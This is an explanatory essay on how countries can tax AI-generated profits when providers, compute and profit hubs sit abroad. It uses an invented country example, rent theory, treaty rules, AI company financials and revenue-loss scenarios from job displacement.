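# Taxing AI profits when the companies and computers are in other countries

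## AI rents and the rules on which country may tax them

International tax rules determine which government may tax income that crosses a border. Their foundations date from the 1920s, when a company that did business in a foreign country usually had premises there. An AI company can sell to customers in a country where it has no office, staff or computers. Under the existing rules, that country often has no right to tax the resulting profit, however large the sales.

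Suppose an insurance brokerage dismisses most of its thirty claims clerks and subscribes to a foreign company's AI service. The clerks used to pay tax on their wages to their own government. The subscription fee goes abroad, and some of it becomes the AI company's profit, which several governments might want to tax. The AI company's parent is resident in its home country. The company may run its models on compute (chips and data centres) in another country and book the profit in a hub, a low-tax country where a multinational records profit from sales made elsewhere. The brokerage is in the market country, whose government has lost wage taxes and would like to replace them.

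### Economic rent and the normal return

The fee has to cover the provider's costs, such as electricity, chips and engineers, and a return for investors, who could have put their money into something else. The normal return is the lowest return that investors will accept given the risk. Profit above that level is economic rent. Companies under perfect competition earn only the normal return (Devereux, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021, *Key Issues in Taxing Profit*). Rent typically requires market power or a scarce resource, such as intellectual property, that rivals cannot easily copy. AI rent is the economic rent that owners of AI models, chips or computing capacity earn.

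Investors respond differently to a tax on each kind of profit. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a January 2026 working paper for the Brookings Institution, advise governments to avoid taxing the normal return, because that discourages investment, and to tax rent heavily where they can identify it. Rent is by definition more than the investor needed in order to go ahead. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which, according to Brookings's note on the paper, had no input into it.)

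In an example from Devereux and colleagues, an investor who needs a 10% return spends 100 on an asset that will be worthless after one period. If the asset brings in 110, the investor earns exactly the required return before tax. A 20% tax on revenue less the cost of the asset takes 2 and leaves 108, so the investor does not invest. If the government also lets the investor deduct the required return of 10, the tax falls to zero and the investment goes ahead. If the asset instead brings in 120, there is a rent of 10, of which the tax takes 2 and the investor keeps 8. With this deduction, the investment remains worth making at any tax rate below 100%.

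A cash-flow tax has the same effect. The government refunds 20 of the 100 when the investor buys the asset and takes 24 of the 120 when the revenue comes in. The investor has then put in 80 and receives 96, again 8 more than the minimum of 88. Conventional company taxes, by contrast, fall on the normal return to shareholders' money as well as on rent.

In practice, a company's accounts don't show how much of its profit is rent. Korinek and Lockwood note that a high profit may only be the reward for a risk that could have turned out badly, and that a cash-flow tax needs a government willing to share losses as well as gains, which is difficult to arrange. Both problems apply to AI. A company may spend heavily on training a model and then sell its output for far more than the cost of running it. Part of that margin repays the cost of training, and part may repay the cost of earlier models that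 failed. Economists call such returns quasi-rents, and if a government taxes them as rent, companies may train fewer models later.

In *Mobile Intellectual Property and the Shift in International Tax Policy*, the tax lawyer Daniel Shaviro (2021) considers this objection for companies such as Google but still treats their profits as rent. He reasons that founders may be so sure of success that taxes hardly affect them, and that a government need not regret discouraging profits that come from market power. His conclusion is less certain for an AI company that has not yet earned back what it spent.

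### Mobile rents and place-bound rents

A tax on rent can also change where a company invests, even if it does not change whether the company invests. A company that could earn the same rent in either of two countries will choose the one where it keeps more after tax. A government that taxes rent therefore needs to know whether the company could earn it elsewhere.

Shaviro shows that a small economy can take little from foreign investors who earn only the normal return. If they can get 6% after tax anywhere in the world, and the country taxes their income at 25%, they will demand 8% before tax. They send the tax to the treasury but bear none of its burden. A country with oil in the ground, by contrast, may be able to offer a foreign company just the normal return and keep the rest, which is the rent, because the company cannot pump that oil anywhere else.

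AI rent is partly mobile and partly tied to a place. A company can copy a trained model to data centres in many countries and assign its legal ownership to a subsidiary in a country of its choice, so a government that taxes owning or running models may drive them abroad. Customers mostly stay where they are. Shaviro, drawing on work by Wei Cui and Nigar Hashimzade, compares the profit from serving them to the profit from oil. Facebook, for example, can operate in both Britain and France, and does so as long as each brings in more than it costs to serve. Shaviro calls this profit location-specific rent, and uses the idea to defend market countries that tax foreign technology companies.

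The comparison suits a social network better than AI. Shaviro contrasts Facebook with a winemaker, who ships a fixed output to one place or another. An AI provider is somewhere between the two. Its model can serve any number of countries at once, but every answer takes time on a chip, and when compute is scarce the provider cannot sell the same chip time twice. If a small country taxed away most of the margin, a provider short of compute might prefer to serve customers elsewhere.

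*The Use and Abuse of Location-Specific Rent* (2023) attacks the idea more generally, arguing that location-specific rent is often impossible to measure and that a given rent often depends on more than one society. The second point applies to an AI service built by engineers in one country, run on chips from another and sold to customers in a third. Shaviro accepts a version of this point, acknowledging that the rents in market countries come from intellectual property that people elsewhere created. *The Mirage of Mobile Capital* disputes the word "mobile" because companies can use intellectual property in many places at once, so it is never in one place to begin with. The mobility that matters to a tax authority is the company's freedom to choose where it books profit and puts its data centres.

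### Home, source and market

Economics alone does not determine where a profit arises. In the first part of the same article (2020), Shaviro imagines living in New York, writing novels in Tagalog and selling them only to readers in the Philippines. The United States has a claim to tax the income because the writing happened there, and the Philippines has one because the readers are there, while Brazil has none. But there is no way to calculate the American and Philippine shares of the profit, because there would have been no profit without both the writer and the readers.

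Governments used treaties to stop two countries from each taxing the same income in full, and they worked out the first rules under the League of Nations in the 1920s. *The Ancien Régime, 1923–1979* (Avi-Yonah and Kim, 2025) describes the principle behind those rules, which separates active business income from passive income. The country where the business activity takes place, known as the source country, has the first claim to tax active business income, while the home country has the first claim to tax passive income such as interest and dividends.

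An AI subscription normally produces business income, but under this bargain the market country does not count as the source of that income just because the customers are there. *Article 7* of the model treaty of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, gives the home country the sole right to tax a company's business profits unless the company does business in the other country through a "permanent establishment", or taxable presence. The OECD's *Model Convention* defines this as a fixed place of business, and its examples include a branch, an office and a factory.

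Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, that this test made sense when a company needed premises to take any real part in a foreign market. By 2024 services made up 27.2% of world trade, and companies can now supply software, cloud computing and much else on a large scale with no local presence. Some treaties give the source country more room to tax than others. The United Nations (2006) describes its model treaty as a compromise that gives more weight to source taxation than the OECD's model does, with a less restrictive definition of a permanent establishment. A country that has no treaty with the home country can write any test into its own law, though it may struggle to collect the tax from a company with no people or property there.

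If an AI company opens a subsidiary in the market country, the subsidiary pays tax there on its own profit. It will usually have to pay the rest of the group to use the model, which reduces that profit. Setting prices within a group is called transfer pricing, and the arm's length principle requires these prices to match what unrelated companies would have agreed. Often there is no comparable deal between unrelated companies, which Hebous and colleagues identify as an opening for companies to shift profit out of market countries. Trade between affiliated companies is substantial, accounting for 54% of American exports of digitally deliverable services in 2023.

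### Taxes that do not depend on an office

A country can charge a foreign business company tax, the ordinary tax on a company's profit, only if the business has a taxable presence there. A market country has other options. With a withholding tax, the local payer deducts a percentage from a payment to a foreign recipient and hands it to the government. The recipient doesn't need a local office for this to work, but treaties often limit or rule out withholding taxes. A digital services tax (DST) applies to a large company's gross revenue from specified digital services in a country, whether or not the company makes a profit. Governments have designed DSTs to fall outside the treaties.

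Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on final consumption. Businesses collect it on their sales and can reclaim what they paid on their own purchases. Income tax treaties do not restrict VAT because they deal with other taxes. The 1977 version of the OECD's *Model Convention for the Avoidance of Double Taxation*, for example, covers taxes on income and capital, according to its full title. VAT also applies to transactions, so a government can require a foreign seller to register and pay it without first working out how much profit the seller made or where. Hebous and colleagues caution that VAT's success in collecting from sellers with no local presence therefore carries over only in part to company tax. To tax a foreign seller's profit, a government still has to decide how much of that profit belongs to its country.

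Under the global minimum tax, which governments agreed to in 2021, large multinationals pay at least 15% on their profit in each country. Some tax specialists would go further and replace the arm's length principle with a formula that divides a multinational's worldwide profit between countries, for instance in proportion to sales.

Tax advisers and officials disagree about whether AI calls for any change to these rules. KPMG's *Taxation of artificial intelligence (AI) under existing rules, challenges of alternative proposals* (2026) argues that generative AI fits the present system. In June 2026, a US official said it would be a mistake to bring AI into international talks on taxing the digital economy (Moses 2026, *AI Not Ripe For Int'l Tax Discussions, US Official Says*). The IMF paper expects AI services to add to the pressure on the rules. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa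 Pay Taxes?*, oppose special taxes on AI but want tax policy to capture the rents of the digital era. Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides are addressing different questions, since the existing rules may apply unambiguously to an AI subscription and still give the market country no company tax on the provider's profit.

### Country S

Country S is an invented small economy with illustrative figures. Its businesses and households buy AI services from a foreign provider that has no office, staff or computers in the country and no ownership ties to its customers. The amounts are in millions a year, before VAT.

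| Item | Country S |
|---|---|
| AI services bought by businesses | 700 |
| AI services bought by households | 300 |
| Total paid to the foreign provider | 1,000 |
| Provider's costs, including a normal return | 600 |
| Provider's rent | 400 |
| Tax on company profit | 20% |
| Average tax on wages | 30% |
| Tax on consumption | 15% |

The 700 million that businesses spend on AI is a cost of earning their income, so they deduct it from their taxable profit. Suppose these businesses have total sales of 3,000 million and other costs of 2,000 million. After deducting the AI bill, they have a taxable profit of 300 million and pay 60 million in company tax. Without the deduction, their taxable profit would be 1,000 million and they would pay 200 million. The deduction therefore saves them 140 million, which is 20% of 700 million. Wages are deductible too, so a business that replaces a wage bill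 with an AI bill of the same size pays the same company tax as before, but Country S could tax the employees on their wages. Households cannot deduct the 300 million they spend on AI, and that spending does not affect the company tax that local businesses owe.

The provider receives 1,000 million and has costs of 600 million, leaving a rent of 400 million. Country S would collect 80 million from that rent at its ordinary rate of 20% if it had the right to tax it. A conventional company tax would raise somewhat more, because it would also fall on part of the normal return included in the 600 million. But the provider has no taxable presence in Country S, so Country S collects no company tax from it. The home country may tax the 400 million, or the provider may have booked it in a low-tax hub.

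## Which companies earn the profits from AI

A customer's payment for AI usually passes through a chain of companies, although in the Country S example a single foreign provider earns the whole rent of 400 million. An accountant might subscribe to an application whose maker pays a model company, which rents compute from a cloud company, which buys chips from a chip designer. Each company deducts what it pays to the next one and owes company tax only on what is left. In late 2026 the chip designer Nvidia, at the far end of this chain, had the clearest profits from AI, while leading model companies were losing money or roughly breaking even.

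### Chips

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that. Making its products cost about a quarter of revenue and other operating expenses were $9.2 billion, which left an operating profit (profit before interest and tax) of $77.5 billion. Net income, after tax and other items, was $65.3 billion.

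Nvidia therefore kept about 67 cents of every dollar of sales as operating profit. Some of this is a quasi-rent on past research, but the margin is too large to explain easily as a normal return on investors' money, so most of it is probably rent. The operating margin may shrink, because Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

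### Data centres and cloud

The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products that quarter. Their profit from renting out AI compute is harder to establish, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it alongside many other services. Their customers' accounts give some idea of it. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors. That was 58% of its revenue.

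Anthropic attributed $5.0 billion of its costs to compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts (filing quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The higher price suggests that companies with spare capacity were earning a scarcity rent, though part of the difference may compensate them for the risk that their machines will be idle later.

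Cloud companies also make money as resellers. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). These partners keep a share of what the customer pays, but Anthropic counts the full payment as its own revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* criticises this practice for inflating Anthropic's headline revenue.

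Some cloud companies also own part of the model companies. Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares (capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Investors can thus profit from a model company's expected rent long before the company reports any taxable profit.

### Models

Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, had completed its first public sale of shares by November 20, 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports results that look very different from Nvidia's. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

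| | Nvidia, quarter to October 25, 2026 | Anthropic, quarter to September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 | 17.0 |
| Operating profit or loss | 77.5 | −0.6 |
| Operating profit or loss as a share of revenue | 67% | −3% |
| Net income or loss | 65.3 | −23.3 |

Nvidia's operating profit was more than four times Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It attributed the change mainly to short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

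The much larger net loss comes mostly from an accounting charge on Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, it had to record a higher value for the notes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, excludes this charge and calls the company profitable because its cash flow in the first half of the year was $3.9 billion. Phillips still presents it as a business that repeatedly needs new capital. For company tax, the operating result is a better guide than the net loss, but only a rough one, because tax law has its own rules on what a company can deduct and when.

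Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, was further from profit in 2025. According to capefearadvisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, and nearly half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, one of its investors.

### Applications and business users

Application companies build products such as coding assistants and contract-review tools on top of models. Many are private and publish no accounts, so their profits are hard to compare with those of Nvidia or Anthropic. Their bargaining position depends on how easily they can change supplier. Sacra reports that Cursor, a coding company, built its Composer 2.5 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. Application companies can evidently resist high model prices,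 but their suppliers may also enter their market.

Businesses that use AI services, like the insurance brokerage that replaced its claims clerks, are at the end of the chain. If the AI service costs less than the clerks did, the brokerage at first keeps the difference as extra profit, which its own government can tax. Once other brokerages do the same, competition may lead them to pass much of the saving on to policyholders as lower fees.

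It is hard to tell how much of the brokerage's profit comes from AI, because the brokerage may also have raised its fees or lost a competitor. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that a special tax on AI would require lawmakers to choose between developers, data-centre owners and the companies that deploy AI, even though "AI-ness" is hard to define. An ordinary company tax avoids this problem because it applies to all of a company's profit, whatever the source.

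### How past losses delay tax

A company with no taxable profit generally owes no company tax in its home country, in a hub or in a market country. Its local subsidiaries may still owe some tax, because a parent that pays a subsidiary its costs plus a small margin creates a small profit there.

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney. Its total revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, so foreign customers paid it roughly $1.5 billion. But the company as a whole made an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Reuters, as cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The countries where its customers were located would therefore have had no profit to tax, even if they had been entitled to tax a share of its worldwide profit.

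Losses also reduce tax after a company becomes profitable. Most countries let a company carry a loss forward, which means deducting it from profit in later years. Anthropic's operating losses were $2.98 billion in 2024, $8.06 billion in 2025 and $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $12.3 billion altogether. The amount it can carry forward for tax may be quite different, but the total gives a sense of scale.

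Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the company's place of incorporation, so Anthropic's home country is the United States. US federal law generally lets companies carry losses forward indefinitely, but those losses can offset no more than 80% of taxable income in any year.

Suppose the provider in the Country S example did have a taxable presence there, made a taxable profit each year equal to its rent of 400 million, and could deduct past losses of 1,000 million from that profit. Without the losses, it would pay 80 million in tax a year, or 320 million over four years. The table shows what it would pay after deducting the losses, in millions.

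| Year | Profit before past losses | Tax, no limit on the deduction | Tax, deduction limited to 80% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 400 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 400 | 40 | 16 |
| 4 | 400 | 80 | 72 |
| Total | 1,600 | 120 | 120 |

With the limit, Country S gets some money earlier but the same total. By the fifth year the provider has used up its losses and pays the full 80 million under either rule.

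This is not in itself a loophole, because the 120 million in tax is 20% of the 600 million the provider earned over the four years and the earlier loss-making period combined. The deduction lets the provider recover the cost of training earlier models, though usually less fully than a cash-flow tax would, because it comes years later and governments do not normally add interest to old losses. A company such as Google, which develops models alongside profitable businesses, can deduct much of the cost from its other profits straight away.

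A country that gains the right to tax a model company's profit could wait years for much money if the company's compute costs keep rising along with its revenue. Anthropic, for example, has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Sacra also estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. A tax on revenue would bring in money sooner than a tax on profit.

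### Whether model rents will last

Even if model companies become very profitable, competition may take away their rents. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests was falling about 13-fold a year. Falling prices do not prove that rents are shrinking, because a provider whose own costs fall as quickly can keep the same percentage margin. There is a more direct sign of pressure in Anthropic's accounts, where price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan notes.

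Much of the competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Any company with enough compute can host an open-weight model without paying to train it, and competition between hosts should push the price towards the cost of running it.

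A model company can still charge extra while it is ahead. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs five times as much as its Sonnet 5.5 for the same amount of text, although part of that gap may reflect higher running costs. But if rivals catch up in a few months, the company has to pay for more training to regain its lead, and this spending can use up the extra profit.

There are also reasons to expect lasting rents. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and a new rival might need to commit as much money as Anthropic has. Customers build their working methods around a particular model and connect it to their files and software. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, which shows strong demand but not that they would find it hard to leave. According to Dina, Anthropic has warned investors that many of its largest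 customers have no long-term contract. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them after new releases.

Scarce compute is a better reason to expect rents to last, because a rival with an equally good model still cannot serve customers without chips. But these rents go first to whoever owns the chips or data centres. A model company gets a share only if it secured capacity cheaply before others needed it, which may be one benefit of Anthropic's long contracts.

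AI might also widen the gap between companies by speeding up their research. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Rijo quotes the company's statement that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If each AI system speeds up work on the next, a three-month lead could become much harder to close. But rivals can use the same method, and an open-weight developer could hold down the price of ordinary office work without matching the leader.

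Nvidia's accounts already show economic rent, meaning profit above a normal return. Large rents for companies that develop AI models are still a forecast, and simulations of future tax revenue depend heavily on which forecast they use.

### What buyers gain from competition

A country that imports AI would benefit if the model company's rent disappeared. Suppose competition in Country S pushes the price of AI services down until the provider earns only its normal return. If buyers use the same amount as before, they pay 600 million instead of 1,000 million. Businesses save 280 million and households save 120 million.

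If the businesses keep their saving as profit, they pay 56 million more in company tax. If they instead pass it on as higher wages or lower prices, Country S taxes some of it when employees earn or spend the money. Savings that exporters pass to foreign customers leave the country. Households can spend their 120 million on other things, but this brings in extra VAT only if they had not been paying VAT on their AI subscriptions.

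The 56 million is less than the 80 million that a tax on the provider's rent would have raised. But the country's residents and treasury together gain up to 400 million when the price falls.

Competition between model companies does not remove the rent earned further up the supply chain. Suppose that 100 million of the provider's 600 million in costs is rent for the company that designed the chips. Competition can then push the price down only to 600 million, although the service could have been provided for 500 million. Even if Country S had the right to tax the provider's profit, it could not tax this 100 million, because the provider deducts it as part of the cost of compute. The chip designer may have sold its chips to a cloud company in a third country and have no dealings with Country S. Buyers in Country S pay its rent only as part of the price of the AI service.

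## How importing AI changes a country's tax revenue

When a business replaces employees with an imported AI service, its government loses the tax on their wages. The government gets some of that money back through company tax, because the savings increase the business's profit. How much of the loss this offsets depends on the tax rates, the price of the AI service and what the former employees do next.

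Suppose businesses in Country S replace employees who earned 1,500 million a year with AI services that cost 700 million a year. The government taxed those wages at 30%, so it loses 450 million. The businesses' costs fall by 800 million. If they keep this as profit, they pay 20% of it, or 160 million, in extra company tax, and the government's revenue falls by 290 million overall.

(With the sales of 3,000 million used earlier to illustrate the deduction, these businesses would have started with a loss, and some of the extra profit would have gone untaxed. Here their sales are 4,000 million, so their profit rises from 500 million to 1,300 million.)

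The loss of 290 million has two causes. Country S taxes profit less than wages, so moving 1,500 million from wages to profit would cost it 150 million even if the AI were free. The other 140 million is the company tax that businesses save by deducting the 700 million fee. The foreign provider pays no company tax in Country S, whereas a local supplier and its employees would pay tax on much of the same money.

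In Country S, the 30% covers income tax and social contributions, the payments from employers and employees that fund benefits in many countries. Faivre and Cen point out that these payroll taxes pay for retirement and health care, which may come under more strain when people lose their jobs. A pension fund can therefore run short while the general budget gains some company tax.

### Rehiring, dearer AI and lower prices

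If half of the former employees find equally paid jobs, the government recovers 225 million and its loss shrinks to 65 million. The country as a whole gains despite this loss, because the new jobs add 750 million to national income, slightly more than the 700 million that goes abroad. Residents' income after tax rises by 115 million. About 64% of the former employees would have to find such jobs for the government's loss to disappear.

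Now suppose that nobody finds a new job and the provider raises its fee to businesses to 1,400 million. The businesses would still pay it, because their old wage bill was higher. But they would save only 100 million and pay 20 million in tax on that saving. The treasury's loss would grow to 430 million.

The treasury can also lose the extra company tax when the AI stays cheap. If competition forces the local businesses to cut their prices by the full 800 million they saved, their profits don't rise, so they pay no extra company tax to offset the 450 million lost in wage taxes. Customers benefit from the lower prices but don't pay income tax on that benefit. Households that spend the savings on other goods pay roughly the same VAT as before, since VAT is a percentage of what they spend. They would pay more only if they moved their spending from something exempt, as insurance often is, to something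 taxable.

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes US scenarios that differ in whether workers find new jobs and whether providers sell AI at a monopoly price or at cost. Under monopoly pricing, most of the lost wages become company profit, but the government would have to roughly double company tax rates to tax that profit as heavily as labour. If providers sell AI at cost, cheap AI products may undercut many existing firms, and tax receipts could fall along with prices even if the economy produced as much as before. Monopoly pricing is worse for an importing country than for the United States because much of the profit belongs to a foreign company.

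### VAT and benefit spending

The losses so far exclude VAT. In the first case, the former employees lose 1,050 million in take-home pay and the owners of the businesses gain 640 million after company tax. If all of them live in Country S and spend everything they earn on taxable goods, total spending falls by 410 million. At a VAT rate of 15%, about 53 million of that would have been VAT. The table applies the same assumptions to each case, with amounts in millions a year.

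| Case | Wage taxes | Company tax | Change before VAT | VAT | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI costs 700, no rehiring | −450 | +160 | −290 | −53 | −343 |
| AI costs 700, half find equally paid jobs | −225 | +160 | −65 | +15 | −50 |
| AI costs 1,400, no rehiring | −450 | +20 | −430 | −127 | −557 |
| AI costs 700, no rehiring, businesses cut prices by 800 | −450 | 0 | −450 | −137 | −587 |

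If the owners save their extra profit or live abroad, VAT revenue falls further. In the first case, it could fall by as much as 137 million.

Unemployment benefits could cost more than the lost taxes. If Country S paid unemployed people 40% of their former wages, it would spend 600 million a year when nobody found a new job and 300 million when half did. Some of this would come back as VAT when recipients spent it.

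### How far countries rely on wage taxes

Country S's tax rate on wages is not unusually high. Across the OECD, income tax and social contributions, minus cash benefits, averaged 35.1% of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

According to *Revenue Statistics 2025* (OECD, 2025), social contributions made up 25.5% of the average OECD country's tax revenue in 2023, personal income tax 23.7%, VAT 20.5% and company tax 11.9%. Some personal income tax comes from pensions, investments and self-employment. But the OECD estimates in a special chapter of the same report that employees' earnings were the largest source of this tax in all 29 countries covered, and supplied between 60% and 80% of it in 15 of them. In Italy, pensions and benefits supplied almost 30% of personal income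 tax, and AI does not directly threaten that revenue.

Applying the 60% to 80% range to the OECD average suggests that taxes on employment bring in 40% to 45% of all revenue. This estimate is rough because it counts all social contributions, including those self-employed people pay.

A country's exposure depends on the gap between its tax rates on labour and capital, as well as on its dependence on wage taxes. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculate that European Union countries together tax labour income at 37% and capital income at about 20%. The gap ranges from about 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia, so the same shift from wages to profit would cost Slovakia far more.

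The loss of tax revenue also depends on whose jobs disappear. In the RAND research brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) estimates that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, software developers and other highly paid workers most affected. Income tax rates usually rise with earnings, so losing one highly paid job costs a government more than losing several low-paid ones.

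### The Windfall Trust's 15% estimate

Tax revenue in developed countries could fall by 15% in the worst case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The figure comes from the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with the economic harm that AI could do. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated an "average OECD country" under six scenarios. Total revenue over ten years ranged from roughly flat under the most favourable assumptions to as much as 15% lower under the least favourable.

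Revenue falls in the simulation for reasons that also apply to Country S. Income moves from wages to more lightly taxed profits, some of those profits go to companies abroad, and some of the gains reach consumers as lower prices or free services. The 15% covers the whole decade, so if the losses build up gradually, revenue in the final years would be down by more than that. The worst result reaches 28% when extra spending on support for displaced workers is added to the lost revenue.

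According to the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*, 12% of workers lose their jobs even in the Windfall Trust's low-impact scenario, the most favourable one. They include translators, junior developers and paralegals. The effect on the budget is still close to neutral, because domestic companies and consumers keep most of the gains. Deric Cheng, one of the simulation's creators, called this "a little less disruptive than we might have expected".

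That result may not hold for a country that imports AI, because it depends on the gains staying in the country. Ieong and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and expect the effects to vary considerably with a country's tax structure, population and terms of trade.

### If AI raises output

Country S's businesses use AI to do the same work with fewer people, but they could instead keep their staff and produce more. Suppose the AI costs 700 million and helps existing employees do extra work worth 1,000 million. The country gains 300 million, and the treasury collects 60 million of it if the businesses keep the gain as profit or 90 million if they pay it out as wages.

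Arun Advani, who directs a tax research centre at Warwick University, told the Financial Times that if AI makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, it could raise wages and consumption and make public services cheaper to run. But Advani was describing the most hopeful case, and also warned that governments need to prepare for a possible "crazy giant shock". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, doubts that AI will displace workers too quickly for governments to cope, and told Bloomberg Government that they can still tax in the usual way when technology changes: "You still have income, you still have consumption. You can tax them."

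The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, calculated how far labour's share of national income would have to fall before US tax revenue fell, and concluded that the drop would have to be sharp (ITIF 2026). If labour receives 60% of income and the economy grows by 4% in a year, total wages fall only if labour's share drops below 57.7%. A fall that large in one year would be very fast by past standards. Bastani and colleagues cite an estimate that labour's share of income in the world's companies fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012.

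Even if revenue does not fall, it may not keep up with government spending, which tends to grow with the economy. A Brookings working paper on the US budget finds that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. If AI caused that rise, side effects could cancel more than half of the improvement. These include lower taxes on capital than on labour, more people claiming income support, and higher pension costs as people live longer.

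Bastani and colleagues model growth and the loss of wage taxes together for the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by about 12%. Wages rise by 2.8% but capital income rises by 23%, so labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Because the tax rate on labour is 17.4 points higher than the rate on capital, this shift leaves revenue short by 0.79% of value added, a measure of output slightly smaller than GDP.

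The deficit grows by 0.87% of value added if public services expand as people's incomes rise, but shrinks by 1.54% if the government keeps services at their original volume. The government could expand services by 7.3% without adding to the deficit.

These results assume that residents own all the capital. Bastani and colleagues also consider a case closer to an AI importer's, in which foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds. If only the investors' home countries tax their income, the deficit grows by 2.9% of value added, whether or not the government tries to hold services down. Residents gain only through higher wages, so they spend less than in the main scenario and pay less consumption tax.

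If the country where the capital is used can tax that income, the deficit grows by only 0.8% of value added when services expand and 0.2% when they don't. The right to tax foreign owners is therefore worth between 2.1% and 2.7% of value added in this model. That estimate may be too high, because it assumes that investors supply just as much capital when tax lowers their return. On the other hand, the model assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work, so it leaves out unemployment and the cost of supporting people without jobs.

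Evidence from 2026 on how many people are losing work to AI is mixed. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, based on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, finds no widespread job losses from AI so far. Few firms said AI had played a major part in staff cuts. In an S&P Global survey of private-sector firms worldwide, the share reporting job losses from AI over the previous year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. The two findings are compatible because S&P Global's figure counts firms, not the jobs each one cut or added.

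The OECD finds that early-career and low-skilled workers are at greater risk, whereas Wenger expects highly paid professionals to suffer most. If the OECD's pattern continues, governments will lose less wage tax per job lost than if Wenger is right, though they may spend as much on benefits.

### Exporters of office services

A country that sells call-centre and other office work to foreign companies, such as the Philippines, can lose tax revenue without importing any AI. If an American bank replaces a Manila call centre with a chatbot, the bank keeps the savings, while the Philippines loses the tax on the workers' wages and on the call-centre company's profit.

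If this happened in Country S, the treasury would lose the 450 million in wage taxes and collect none of the 160 million in extra company tax. If the call-centre company had been making a profit of 100 million, the treasury would lose another 20 million. The company might keep its contract by buying AI itself, but its foreign clients would probably demand a lower price, and the savings would again go abroad.

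Firms in the S&P Global survey had cut jobs in customer service and office support, among other areas, although new positions made up for part of the loss. The result is worldwide, so it doesn't show how exporting countries such as the Philippines are faring.

Displaced workers may also be paid less in their next jobs. If half of those in Country S found work at 80% of their old wages, the treasury would recover 180 million of the lost wage taxes, compared with 225 million if they earned as much as before.

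### Profit hubs

A hub can gain revenue from AI that replaces workers elsewhere. If the provider in the example booked its rent of 400 million in a hub that taxed it at 15%, the hub would collect 60 million a year from sales to Country S alone. The hub would collect this even if it had no customers and lost no jobs of its own.

Ireland is the best-known example of a country that benefits in this way, often because multinationals place ownership of their software there. Irish government figures show that company tax supplied more than a quarter of the country's tax receipts in 2023, excluding social contributions, and that ten companies paid more than half of that company tax. Across 135 countries and territories, company tax averaged 17.3% of tax revenue that year, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026).

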